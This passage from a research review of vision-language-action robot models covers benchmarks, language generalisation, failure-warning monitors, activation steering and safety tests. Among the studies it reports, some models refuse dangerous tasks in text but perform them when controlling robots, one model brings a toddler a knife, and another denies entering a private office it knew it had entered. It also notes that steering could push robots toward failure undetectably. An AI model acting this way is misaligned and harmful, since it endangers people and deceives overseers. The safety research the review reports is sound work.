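| Wording | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 |

The two largest losses, from moving the camera and moving the arm, have little to do with language. Both change the geometry that links the picture to the movement, so a model could represent every object by its name and still fail. Hardware also matters. Without its wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT fell to 16.8% when the outside camera moved.

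The modest loss from new wording doesn't mean that the models understood it, because the rewritten instruction asked for the same task in the same scene. When Fei and colleagues changed the goal itself, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce beside it, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Their conclusion that the models tend to ignore language completely goes too far. They report that a blank instruction seriously hurt OpenVLA-OFT only in the Long suite, but Grant and colleagues found that the model could hardly do the Goal tasks without an instruction.

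Newer models score much higher on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, a VLA built on the Qwen3.5-4B model, without extra training for the changed conditions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a world action model, about two points above π0.5. This model succeeded in 96.2% of runs with a changed starting pose, compared with 6.6% for π0. It also had the best score for new wording, 91.2%, although there is less reason to expect language-like structure in world action models. A model can probably score well on new wording by doing little more than recognising a familiar scene.

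### New combinations and unfamiliar objects

Models tested on these benchmarks usually learn from LIBERO's own recordings, in which an object's name predicts its place. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces training data without that shortcut. Its single-arm set has 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 tasks, each in its own scene with its own selection of other objects. Every scene allows several of the tasks, so the robot can't infer which one to do from the image alone.

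They also measured whether a failing robot had done something else it could have been asked to do. If *S* is the rate of completing the right task and *D* the rate of completing a wrong one, the language-following rate is

*L* = *S*/(*S* + *D*).

Rearranging this gives an estimate of *D* as *S*(1/*L* − 1). For new combinations, π0.5 had an *S* of 46.7% and an *L* of 81.5%, so *D* was about 46.7 × 0.227 = 10.6%. The table lists *D*, estimated in this way, for each test of π0.5.

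| Test | Right task | Language-following rate | Wrong task (estimate) | No task (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 62.8% | 87.6% | 9% | 28% |
| Target on the other half of the table | 68.6% | 84.5% | 13% | 19% |
| New examples of known objects | 55.4% | 76.9% | 17% | 28% |
| New combinations of known subtasks | 46.7% | 81.5% | 11% | 43% |
| New kinds of object | 26.4% | 44.1% | 33% | 40% |

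The result in the second row contrasts with the collapse in LIBERO-PRO. During training, the target objects in these tasks were always on one half of the table, yet π0.5 found them on the other half in most runs. The ten tasks in this test are easier than average. The models generally did somewhat worse than on the same tasks with objects in familiar positions, but they did not simply reach for the old positions.

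When given new combinations of words, π0.5 seldom did the wrong thing. It mostly failed to complete any task, partly because some of these tasks have more steps than any in training. This suggests that it can often work out what an unfamiliar combination means but has trouble carrying out the task. When given new kinds of object, it completed a wrong task more often than the right one, so in those cases it seems to fail to link the word to the object.

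The backbone's web training data probably included those objects, and robot training may have damaged what the model learned about them. Aissi and colleagues describe such forgetting as the usual result of fine-tuning a VLM on robot data. Two further results from Wilcox and colleagues also suggest such a loss. In their two-arm tests, GR00T N1.6, whose backbone stays frozen, succeeded with new kinds of object 26.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for π0.5, although π0.5 did better overall. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model that operated the arms through software tools and had no training on the benchmark, reached 52.4%.

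GPT-6.1-Sol scored only 41.2% on the tasks that were familiar to the other models. All the tasks were equally new to it, so its two scores probably differ because one set of tasks was easier. It was good at picking up and placing objects (64.1%) and poor at passing them from one arm to the other (26.5%). Its advantage is therefore in tasks that depend most on naming things, and it does less well when the movement is difficult.

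### Instructions in other languages

A multilingual backbone may represent "turn on the stove" and its French translation similarly. If the robot model keeps and uses this shared representation, a robot trained only on English instructions should also follow French ones. *Beyond English* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by translating the instructions in LIBERO and another simulated benchmark into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic. (This is not the Chen group that trained steerable policies.) The table shows how many percentage points each model lost in the Goal suite compared with English. The last two models share the multilingual backbone Qwen3-VL.

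| Model | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| π0.5 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL with FAST tokens | 32.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-VL with a GR00T-style action expert | 2.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 75.0 | 92.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT performed no better with a translated instruction than with a blank one. Without any instruction, its score fell by 89 points on Goal but only 8.5 on Long, which supports Grant and colleagues' result over Fei and colleagues'.

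The Qwen3-VL model with the action expert followed Chinese almost as well as English, although its robot training contained no Chinese. This is good evidence that a backbone's knowledge of a language can carry over to movement. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the languages in the backbone's training data. That explains the success with Chinese but not the failures with French, Russian and Arabic, because Qwen's training data included languages other than English and Chinese. Evidently, a backbone's knowledge of a language does not always carry over to the robot's movement.

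When Chen and colleagues put the main verbs and nouns back into English and left the rest in French, π0.5 lost 28 points in Goal instead of 84.5, so it may depend mostly on a few key words. The version with FAST tokens lost far more with Chinese instructions than the one with an action expert. Chen and colleagues think that turning hidden states directly into coded tokens discards meaning that an action expert can still use.

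They also averaged the hidden states of each instruction at a middle layer. In a Qwen3-VL model, English and Chinese versions lay close together and the other languages lay further away. In π0.5, every other language was far from English. To test whether distance was the problem, they trained a model to reduce it. Let *h* be the averaged state for a sentence in another language, *h*(en) the state for its English version, and *U* the directions along which such states vary most. The method adds a penalty of

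1 − cos(*U*ᵀ*h*, *U*ᵀ*h*(en)),

which is zero when the two point the same way along those directions. The sentences were translated questions about photographs, not robot instructions. Success in Goal rose from 10.5% to 77.5% with French and from 22.5% to 92.0% with Arabic, and the average for English across the four suites stayed at 95.3%.

Training on the translated questions accounted for part of the gain, since it helped even without the penalty, though less. Still, the result links shared geometry to behaviour more directly than most studies of robot models do. A robot that had practised only in English began to act on Arabic instructions after training that brought the model's representations of Arabic and English sentences closer together. As with the earlier results on the Goal suite, however, the robot would only need to tell ten instructions apart to succeed.

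### Describing movements in words

Most VLAs use words for the instruction and arbitrary codes or plain numbers for the movement. Two related projects use ordinary words for both. In *LAP* (Language-Action Pre-training), Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) use a fixed template to convert recorded movements into sentences. They add up the gripper's motion over a short interval, with forward, left and up as the positive directions, and round it to whole centimetres and degrees.

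Suppose the gripper has moved 2.1 cm forward, 1.8 cm to the left and 5.2 cm down, and has turned 22 degrees anticlockwise. The training text is then:

"Move down 5 cm, move forward 2 cm, move left 2 cm, rotate counterclockwise 22 degrees."

OpenVLA would represent the same motion as a string of repurposed rare tokens with no prior connection to "down" or "left". The sentence also applies to any arm that can make the motion, however its joints must move.

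A sentence that gives movements in whole centimetres is too coarse to control a gripper, and writing it takes time. The LAP model therefore learns to write such sentences in training but doesn't write them when it runs. Instead, an action expert predicts the exact movements 25 times a second. As in TacitVLA, any benefit has to come from how learning to write the sentences changed the hidden states.

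Zha and colleagues tested LAP on three single-arm robots that were absent from its training data, with two tasks per robot and 20 attempts per task. It succeeded 52% of the time. Publicly released VLAs, including π0.5, all scored 0%, but they were trained on different data. A fairer comparison is with the models that Zha and colleagues trained on the same recordings with the same architecture, and LAP succeeded about twice as often as the best of these. On a robot that was in the training data, LAP led the versions with FAST tokens and with no action tokens by about 15 points.

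Familiar tokens aren't enough by themselves. Another comparison model wrote its movements as strings of ordinary digits, without words such as "forward" or "cm", and it barely moved. LAP also differs from the FAST version in more than wording. Its sentences summarise a whole stretch of movement, and half of them describe the motion relative to the gripper instead of the robot's base. A version with arbitrary codes for the same rounded summaries would show how much the words contribute.

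Hancock, Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording with VLM2VLA, their version of Gemma 3 that describes movements in words. It writes a subtask, a rough plan such as "move down and slightly forward", and then the distances in digits. Their comparison version is the same except that it uses rare tokens in place of the digits.

Gemma averages 63.9% on the eleven question-answering tests with percentage scores, compared with 59.6% for the version with digits, 58.0% for the version with rare tokens and 10.6% for π0.5. Low-rank adaptation therefore seems to have preserved Gemma's abilities whether the model wrote its movements as digits or as rare tokens. The choice did matter when the robot had to use those abilities. In the earlier test with the cartoon character, the version with digits succeeded twice as often as the version with rare tokens, a gap that is unlikely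 to be chance.

VLM2VLA also did much better than OpenVLA when told in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi to pick up a carrot from among other objects. When told to put an eggplant in a pan and then lift a fish, OpenVLA often completed the first part but never attempted the second. VLM2VLA completed both parts more often than the other models, though OpenVLA was better at simple, familiar tasks. Writing out every movement made VLM2VLA slow, with a median of 6.1 seconds for each round of commands.

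### Recombining skills in π0.7

π0.7 provides the broadest evidence that a robot model can recombine what it has learned. Ai and colleagues had it press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan. They had collected no robot data for any of these tasks, and it could often do them from the instruction alone. Longer tasks needed step-by-step coaching, as with the air fryer.

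The tests of π0.7 with reversed roles are closer to Fodor's argument from systematicity. In the training data, the robot always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 usually did so, while earlier models did poorly. It also followed instructions that described an object indirectly, such as the object someone would use to eat soup, more often than earlier models did.

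Written instructions weren't always enough for π0.7. In the recordings, food went from the fridge to the microwave and never back. To move food the other way, π0.7 needed pictures from its image generator. The generator receives the same written subtask, so language still specified the goal, but π0.7 got the decisive information from the pictures.

Pictures also helped π0.7 use a different robot. It had learned to fold shirts on a small two-armed robot, and Ai and colleagues tested it on a pair of much larger and heavier UR5e arms for which they had no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert human operators who were also folding a shirt with those arms for the first time. On the small robot, operators had tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better,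 so it wasn't copying the original path.

Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80% for new tasks and new pairings of task and robot, and often more than 90% for familiar ones. They acknowledge that they can't be sure what is new, because their data covers so many scenes that someone may have recorded a similar movement under another name or during another task. They argue that compositional generalisation amounts to remixing such pieces. That seems reasonable as a description of the behaviour, but a model could remix whole stretches of movement without representing "wipe" and "headphones" separately.

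### Language-like form or more varied data

π0.7 learned from far more varied recordings than the models that fail on LIBERO-PRO, so its success could owe little to language. Ai and colleagues tested the effect of variety by retraining it without the fifth of the data that had the most diverse tasks. On new short tasks, this version did much worse than one that had lost a random fifth. Both versions had the same design and the same amount of data, which makes variety the likely cause.

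More robot data isn't always enough, though. Wilcox and colleagues compared π0 with a model with the same design and starting VLM but without π0's training on a large collection of robot recordings. After both trained on the benchmark's demonstrations, π0 averaged 31.7% with one arm and the other model averaged 22.8%. With two arms, π0 averaged 29.6% and the other model 30.4%, even though π0's earlier data included similar robots.

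The same benchmark indicates roughly how much pretraining on language and images contributes. A policy trained from scratch on the 7,000 single-arm demonstrations averaged 1.1%. Its language-following rate on familiar tasks was 18.9%, compared with 80.0% for the model that started from a VLM without other robot data. The two models also differ in design, and Wilcox and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to such policies' difficulty handling many tasks at once. Even so, a gap this large suggests that 7,000 demonstrations are too few to teach a robot what its instructions mean.

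Zha's and Hancock's groups kept the recordings the same in their comparisons and changed only how the movements were described, so more varied data can't explain those gains. Language-like form and varied data therefore both seem to help, but none of these studies varied the two together. If words mainly make up for missing examples, their advantage might shrink as robot data becomes more varied. One result from Zha and colleagues fits this possibility. When they fine-tuned LAP to hang a roll of tape on a rack with an unfamiliar arm, it needed about 2.5 times fewer demonstrations than the comparison models to make the same progress.

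## Failure warnings, correction and safe behaviour

π0.7 fails in 20 to 40% of its attempts at new tasks, so an operator needs to notice quickly when an attempt is going wrong. Software that put the model's internal states into words could help, for example by showing "holding the mug" when the gripper is empty. But a mistaken reading could stop a robot that was doing well or, worse, reassure the operator while the arm does damage. Even a correct reading of the goal can mislead. The models that Li tested went to where the named object used to be, so a monitor could have displayed "cream cheese" as the target while the gripper closed on something else. The warning signals that researchers have found so far are real but noisy, and models that refuse dangerous requests in text often carry them out when they control a robot.

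### A monitor built on OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues connected two of their 66 OpenVLA probes to DIARC, a program that stores facts and applies logical rules to them. One probe reads facts about objects and the other facts about the robot's actions, each from the layer where those facts were easiest to read.

The operator chooses a command, such as "pick up the bowl next to the ramekin", and DIARC passes it to OpenVLA, which controls an arm in the LIBERO simulator. At every time step, OpenVLA receives a picture and computes a movement, and each probe converts the hidden state from its layer into a probability for every fact. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for on(bowl, plate), 0.80 for inside(bowl, drawer) and 0.05 for grasped(bowl). With a cut-off of 0.5, DIARC adds the first two facts to its list and leaves out the third. A rule that a bowl can't be on the plate and in the drawer at once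 shows that the two listed facts contradict each other.

The contradiction shows that there is an error but doesn't identify its source. The probe may have misread an accurate hidden state, or the hidden state in OpenVLA may no longer represent the bowl's location correctly. The check also misses errors that are consistent with each other. If the bowl has fallen on the floor and the probe still places it on the plate, the probe's output breaks no rule.

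Small error rates add up when a monitor tracks many facts. If it tracks 50 facts and reads each one correctly in 98% of frames, the operator's screen will show an average of one wrong fact per frame.

Lu and colleagues demonstrated the system only in simulation. Its display shows a fact in green when it becomes true and in red when it stops being true, and the operator can replay the episode afterwards. They suggest that DIARC might one day intervene when facts contradict each other, but this version does not change the robot's movements, so it provides no evidence that such monitoring prevents accidents.

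### Warnings that come early enough

A monitor could also estimate whether the whole attempt will fail, without checking individual facts. Yang and Mokalla tested this with π0.5 on LIBERO in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They recorded the action expert's hidden states and its attention to the image, and used probes to read the direction of movement and the state of the gripper. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest signal of failure, while attention was also useful and the gripper probes were less so. A comparison with probes trained on random labels indicated that the signal depended on real directions. Each measure summarised a whole episode, so the study can't show whether a warning would have come in time to help.

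In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) study the timing of failure warnings. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10, where it succeeded in 51.6% of runs, and trained a failure predictor on sparse autoencoder features. To find out when a failure became inevitable, they had the model try again from saved moments in the runs. The point of no return is the moment after which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. The table shows results on held-out runs for three alarm thresholds.

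| Alarm when predicted failure reaches | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At OpenVLA's usual six steps a second, 70 steps take about 12 seconds, which is enough time for a person to press a stop button. False alarms are a bigger problem, especially on a reliable robot. If a robot succeeded in 95 of 100 runs and the rates for the strictest threshold still applied, the operator would get about 13 false alarms and fewer than two useful warnings.

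The predictor used the average state of the image tokens at the very start of the language model. In OpenVLA these states can't depend on the instruction, so the warnings are based on what the camera shows. A separate program given the same video might do just as well.

Rogers and colleagues also tried to describe the warnings in words. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and the arm was usually almost motionless near its target. A vision-language model described what was happening when such features became active, for example that the gripper "hovers close to the moka pot handle without moving the pot". The researchers tested the descriptions on new clips using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The descriptions averaged 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they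 were shuffled between features. But one fluent description scored 0.42, so an operator relying on it would have done worse than guessing.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm either. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera picture with a black rectangle, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, a linear probe picked out the last steps before failure with an AUROC of 0.972. However, the training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions, and the AUROC dropped to 0.689 when the picture was shifted sideways instead. With the picture unaltered, the same probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Not every warning was false, since OpenVLA often failed on these runs too, but few operators would keep paying attention to warnings this frequent.

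Some warning signs of failure can be detected without access to the network. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) examined only the motor commands of three robot controllers over 450 runs. Frequent reversals in the arm's direction predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.93. These reversals may reflect what Yang and Mokalla found inside π0.5, since uncertainty about where to move is likely to make the arm change direction.

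### Carrying an object that isn't there

Sometimes a robot closes its gripper on empty air, then moves to the plate and opens the gripper as if to release something. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination, because the robot acts as though it had reached a state that it hasn't. Touching an object but failing to hold it doesn't count as state hallucination, but carrying on afterwards with an empty gripper does.

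In such runs, the models paid less attention to the gripper and the target object and more to the background. Lee and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the image tokens and gave each feature a score,

*s* = *m*(hallucinated failures) − ½ [*m*(clean successes) + *m*(other failures)],

where *m* is the feature's average peak activity in each kind of run. A feature with averages of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Using this score and two related ones, they selected five features to suppress and five to strengthen, each tied to a region of the picture such as the gripper. They then retrained the models to make that change.

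In OpenVLA, hallucinations fell from 70% of simulated runs to 44%, and task success rose from 26% to 58%. In π0.5, tested on kitchen tasks, hallucinations fell from 40.0% to 22.9% and success rose from 41.9% to 54.3%. In 50 runs on a real arm with both models, failures with hallucinations fell by 22 percentage points. Simply training the models to avoid the movements they had made in hallucinated runs made them perform much worse. OpenVLA then hallucinated in 84% of runs and never completed a task.

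The name suggests that the model represents the bowl as being in the gripper, but the definition concerns only behaviour, and the model might just be continuing a familiar sequence of movements. A probe for grasped(bowl) could help to show which is happening. However, the one in the DIARC system was trained only on successful episodes, in which the robot always ended up holding the bowl, so it might well output "grasped" after a failed grasp too. A sensor that measures how far the gripper has closed would often reveal that it is empty. The most useful alarm might be one that goes off when the probe decodes "grasped" from the hidden state but the sensor indicates an empty gripper.

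Lee and colleagues used their features for retraining rather than as an alarm, so they give no false-alarm rate. The features would also make a poor alarm after retraining, because once training has directly suppressed a feature, its inactivity no longer shows that the robot is behaving properly.

### Steering towards successful states

COAST, a method from the University of Pennsylvania, corrects a robot without retraining it. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, record hidden states during 15 runs of a task, usually from the action expert, and build one filter from the successful runs and another from the failures. Each filter is

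*C* = *R*(*R* + *α*⁻²*I*)⁻¹,

where *R* describes how much the hidden states vary in each direction, *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and *α* sets how much gets through. The filter multiplies a direction with variance *λ* by *λ*/(*λ* + *α*⁻²). With *α* = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 0.9 of its value, and one with variance 0.1 keeps only 0.09.

COAST then combines the success filter with the opposite of the failure filter, *I* − *C*. If the two have weights *a* and *b* along the same direction, the combined weight is

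1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* − 1).

Suppose the success filter keeps 0.9 of the value along each of two directions, while the failure filter keeps 0.2 along the first and 0.9 along the second. Subtracting the failure weights from 1 gives 0.8 and 0.1, and combining these with the success weights gives about 0.73 and 0.10. The combined filter therefore keeps most of the direction that varies mainly in successful runs and little of the one common to both outcomes. To keep the model stable, COAST blends the filtered state with the original. An equal blend keeps 87% of the value along the first direction and 55% along the second.

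On LIBERO-10, COAST raised π0.5's average success from 43% to 80%. Adding a single direction to the hidden states raised it by only 4 points, and fine-tuning on the same 15 runs lowered it by 3. The researchers chose an early version of π0.5 that still failed often, so a fully trained model would have much less to gain. On a real robot arm, using a version of π0.5 with no extra training on the three test tasks, success rose by about 40 points on average over 15 trials per task.

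COAST adjusts every movement and raises no alarms, so it has no false-alarm rate, but it can make a robot perform worse. A filter built from a drawer-opening task lowered success at placing a coffee mug by 20 points. Miao and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same method to steer a robot towards failure, and that this would be hard to detect from the robot's movements alone. They recommend keeping a record of every filter in use.

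Miao and colleagues conclude that VLAs already contain much of the knowledge they need but don't use it when generating movements. Their results show that hidden states contain information that can improve the outcome, but not that this information resembles language. No step of the method involves words, and it also raised the success rate of Diffusion Policy, a controller without a language-model backbone, from 32% to 46%.

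### Knowing about danger

None of these methods addresses a robot that competently does something dangerous. Developers often test for this by asking models questions about safety. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google's report on its first robot models of that name, used a benchmark called ASIMOV, with scenarios drawn partly from real injury reports, and found that the models understood physical safety well. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the next version, whose questions include which injury is most likely in a scene, how severe it would be, and whether a given action would increase or reduce the risk.

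*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced that version, also tested whether models keep within a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms, and recognise danger in videos. Models tended to score lower on actions, images and videos than on text. Google DeepMind (2026) has since added a test of whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

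Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, measured the gap between answering and acting. They gave seven general-purpose models the same five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a screwdriver in a toaster, and varied only how the models responded. The table shows how often the models refused for safety reasons. All robot control was in simulation.

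| What the model does | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Explains the task to a user in text | 73% |
| Describes its plan as a robot in text | 84% |
| Writes code for the robot, without pictures | 25% |
| Sees pictures and commands gripper positions | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Sees pictures and commands joint angles | 19% |

On a real two-armed robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper commands. Three of them also controlled the joints and refused 41% of those 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

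Poor vision explains some of this. When the task was to stab a baby doll, two models described the doll as a bag. But giving the models a list of the objects made no difference overall. With the same list, they refused the burner task in 51 of 70 text samples but never refused it when they controlled the gripper. They went ahead with the burner task in 174 real runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although they cite these dangers in text.

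One mark of a language-like format is that conclusions follow automatically from what a system represents. These models can infer "explosion" from "compressed air" and "burner" when they write an answer, but rarely when they choose where to move a gripper. They clearly have the words, so the failure is in using them to guide action. The exact percentages are less certain, because each task had only one wording and a language model judged the simulated runs.

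Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found a similar gap in five Claude models from Anthropic. The models nearly always behaved safely in written versions of six everyday situations, but did so much less often when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in everyday use. They attribute much of the problem to the models' poor understanding of their surroundings.

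A separate risk is that people can manipulate a robot's instructions or training data to make it act harmfully. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon achieved 99.5% resistance to such manipulation. But Sun and colleagues found failures with little or no manipulation, so high resistance to attacks doesn't rule out those failures.

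### Learning not to move

The models in those two studies can write a refusal, but a typical VLA outputs only movements, so it can refuse only by moving differently. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLAs do this in *HazardArena*, using pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. If a robot can do the safe task but avoids the dangerous one, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

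Researchers fine-tuned π0 only on safe tasks and ran it on a real arm, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous objects and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In simulation, four VLAs got better at the dangerous tasks as they trained on the safe ones. Completion rates understate the danger, because a robot may drop the object at the last moment. The simulated π0 completed 33% of dangerous tasks but came close to causing harm in 61%.

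The researchers then added recordings in which the arm, given a dangerous instruction, begins to approach and then returns to a safe position. The real arm went from completing 39.6% of dangerous tasks to 0.4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. A VLA can therefore learn to hold back from examples, and π0.5 may have lacked such examples when Grant and colleagues told it "do not".

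It is less clear that π0 learned what makes an instruction dangerous. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs with similar wording and scenes, such as those involving the baby, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the models partly match surface patterns. They also suspect that training on movements suppresses or bypasses safety knowledge from the backbone, because a separate VLM recognised many of the hazards. But that VLM was Qwen3-VL-32B, which is much larger than π0's backbone, so its performance is weak evidence that the backbone ever had the same knowledge.

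Examining the network's hidden states could help settle this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes models whose hidden states hardly react to a changed instruction from models whose hidden states change but whose action expert uses only part of the change. If "do not" clearly changes the hidden states but not the arm's movement, protecting the backbone won't help, and the action expert needs training.

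*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) points out that the right way to stop depends on the robot's current state. For example, an arm holding a full pan can't simply open its gripper.

### Force limits and collision checks

Conventional safeguards work regardless of what the model represents. A force limit stops the motors from pushing too hard, and a collision check blocks a path that would hit a known obstacle. Engineers can test both without knowing what any hidden state means, and neither depends on a probe that may fail in a new kitchen. However, these safeguards do not detect task failures. *How VLAs Fail Differently* found that speed checks are the most common safety mechanism in code for running VLAs but predict task failure poorly, with an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.69. Speed checks are still worth keeping because a slower arm does less damage if it hits someone.

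These safeguards can't detect when the meaning of a task is harmful. In the pairs from *HazardArena*, handing over a toy takes about the same movement as handing over a knife, so a limit on force or speed would allow both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* therefore recommends combining a reasoning model that judges the meaning of a task with low-level controllers that limit force and avoid collisions.

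A monitor can judge whether a task is dangerous without reading hidden states. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B the camera picture and the instruction and let it halt the robot before harm occurred. Averaged over seven kinds of hazard, it caught 77% of dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but missed every case of damage to property, such as throwing away a ring. A monitor that reads internal states would have to improve on this outside check. It is most likely to do so when the instruction and the scene look harmless but the model is about to do something else, such as reaching for where a cup used to stand when someone's hand is there now.
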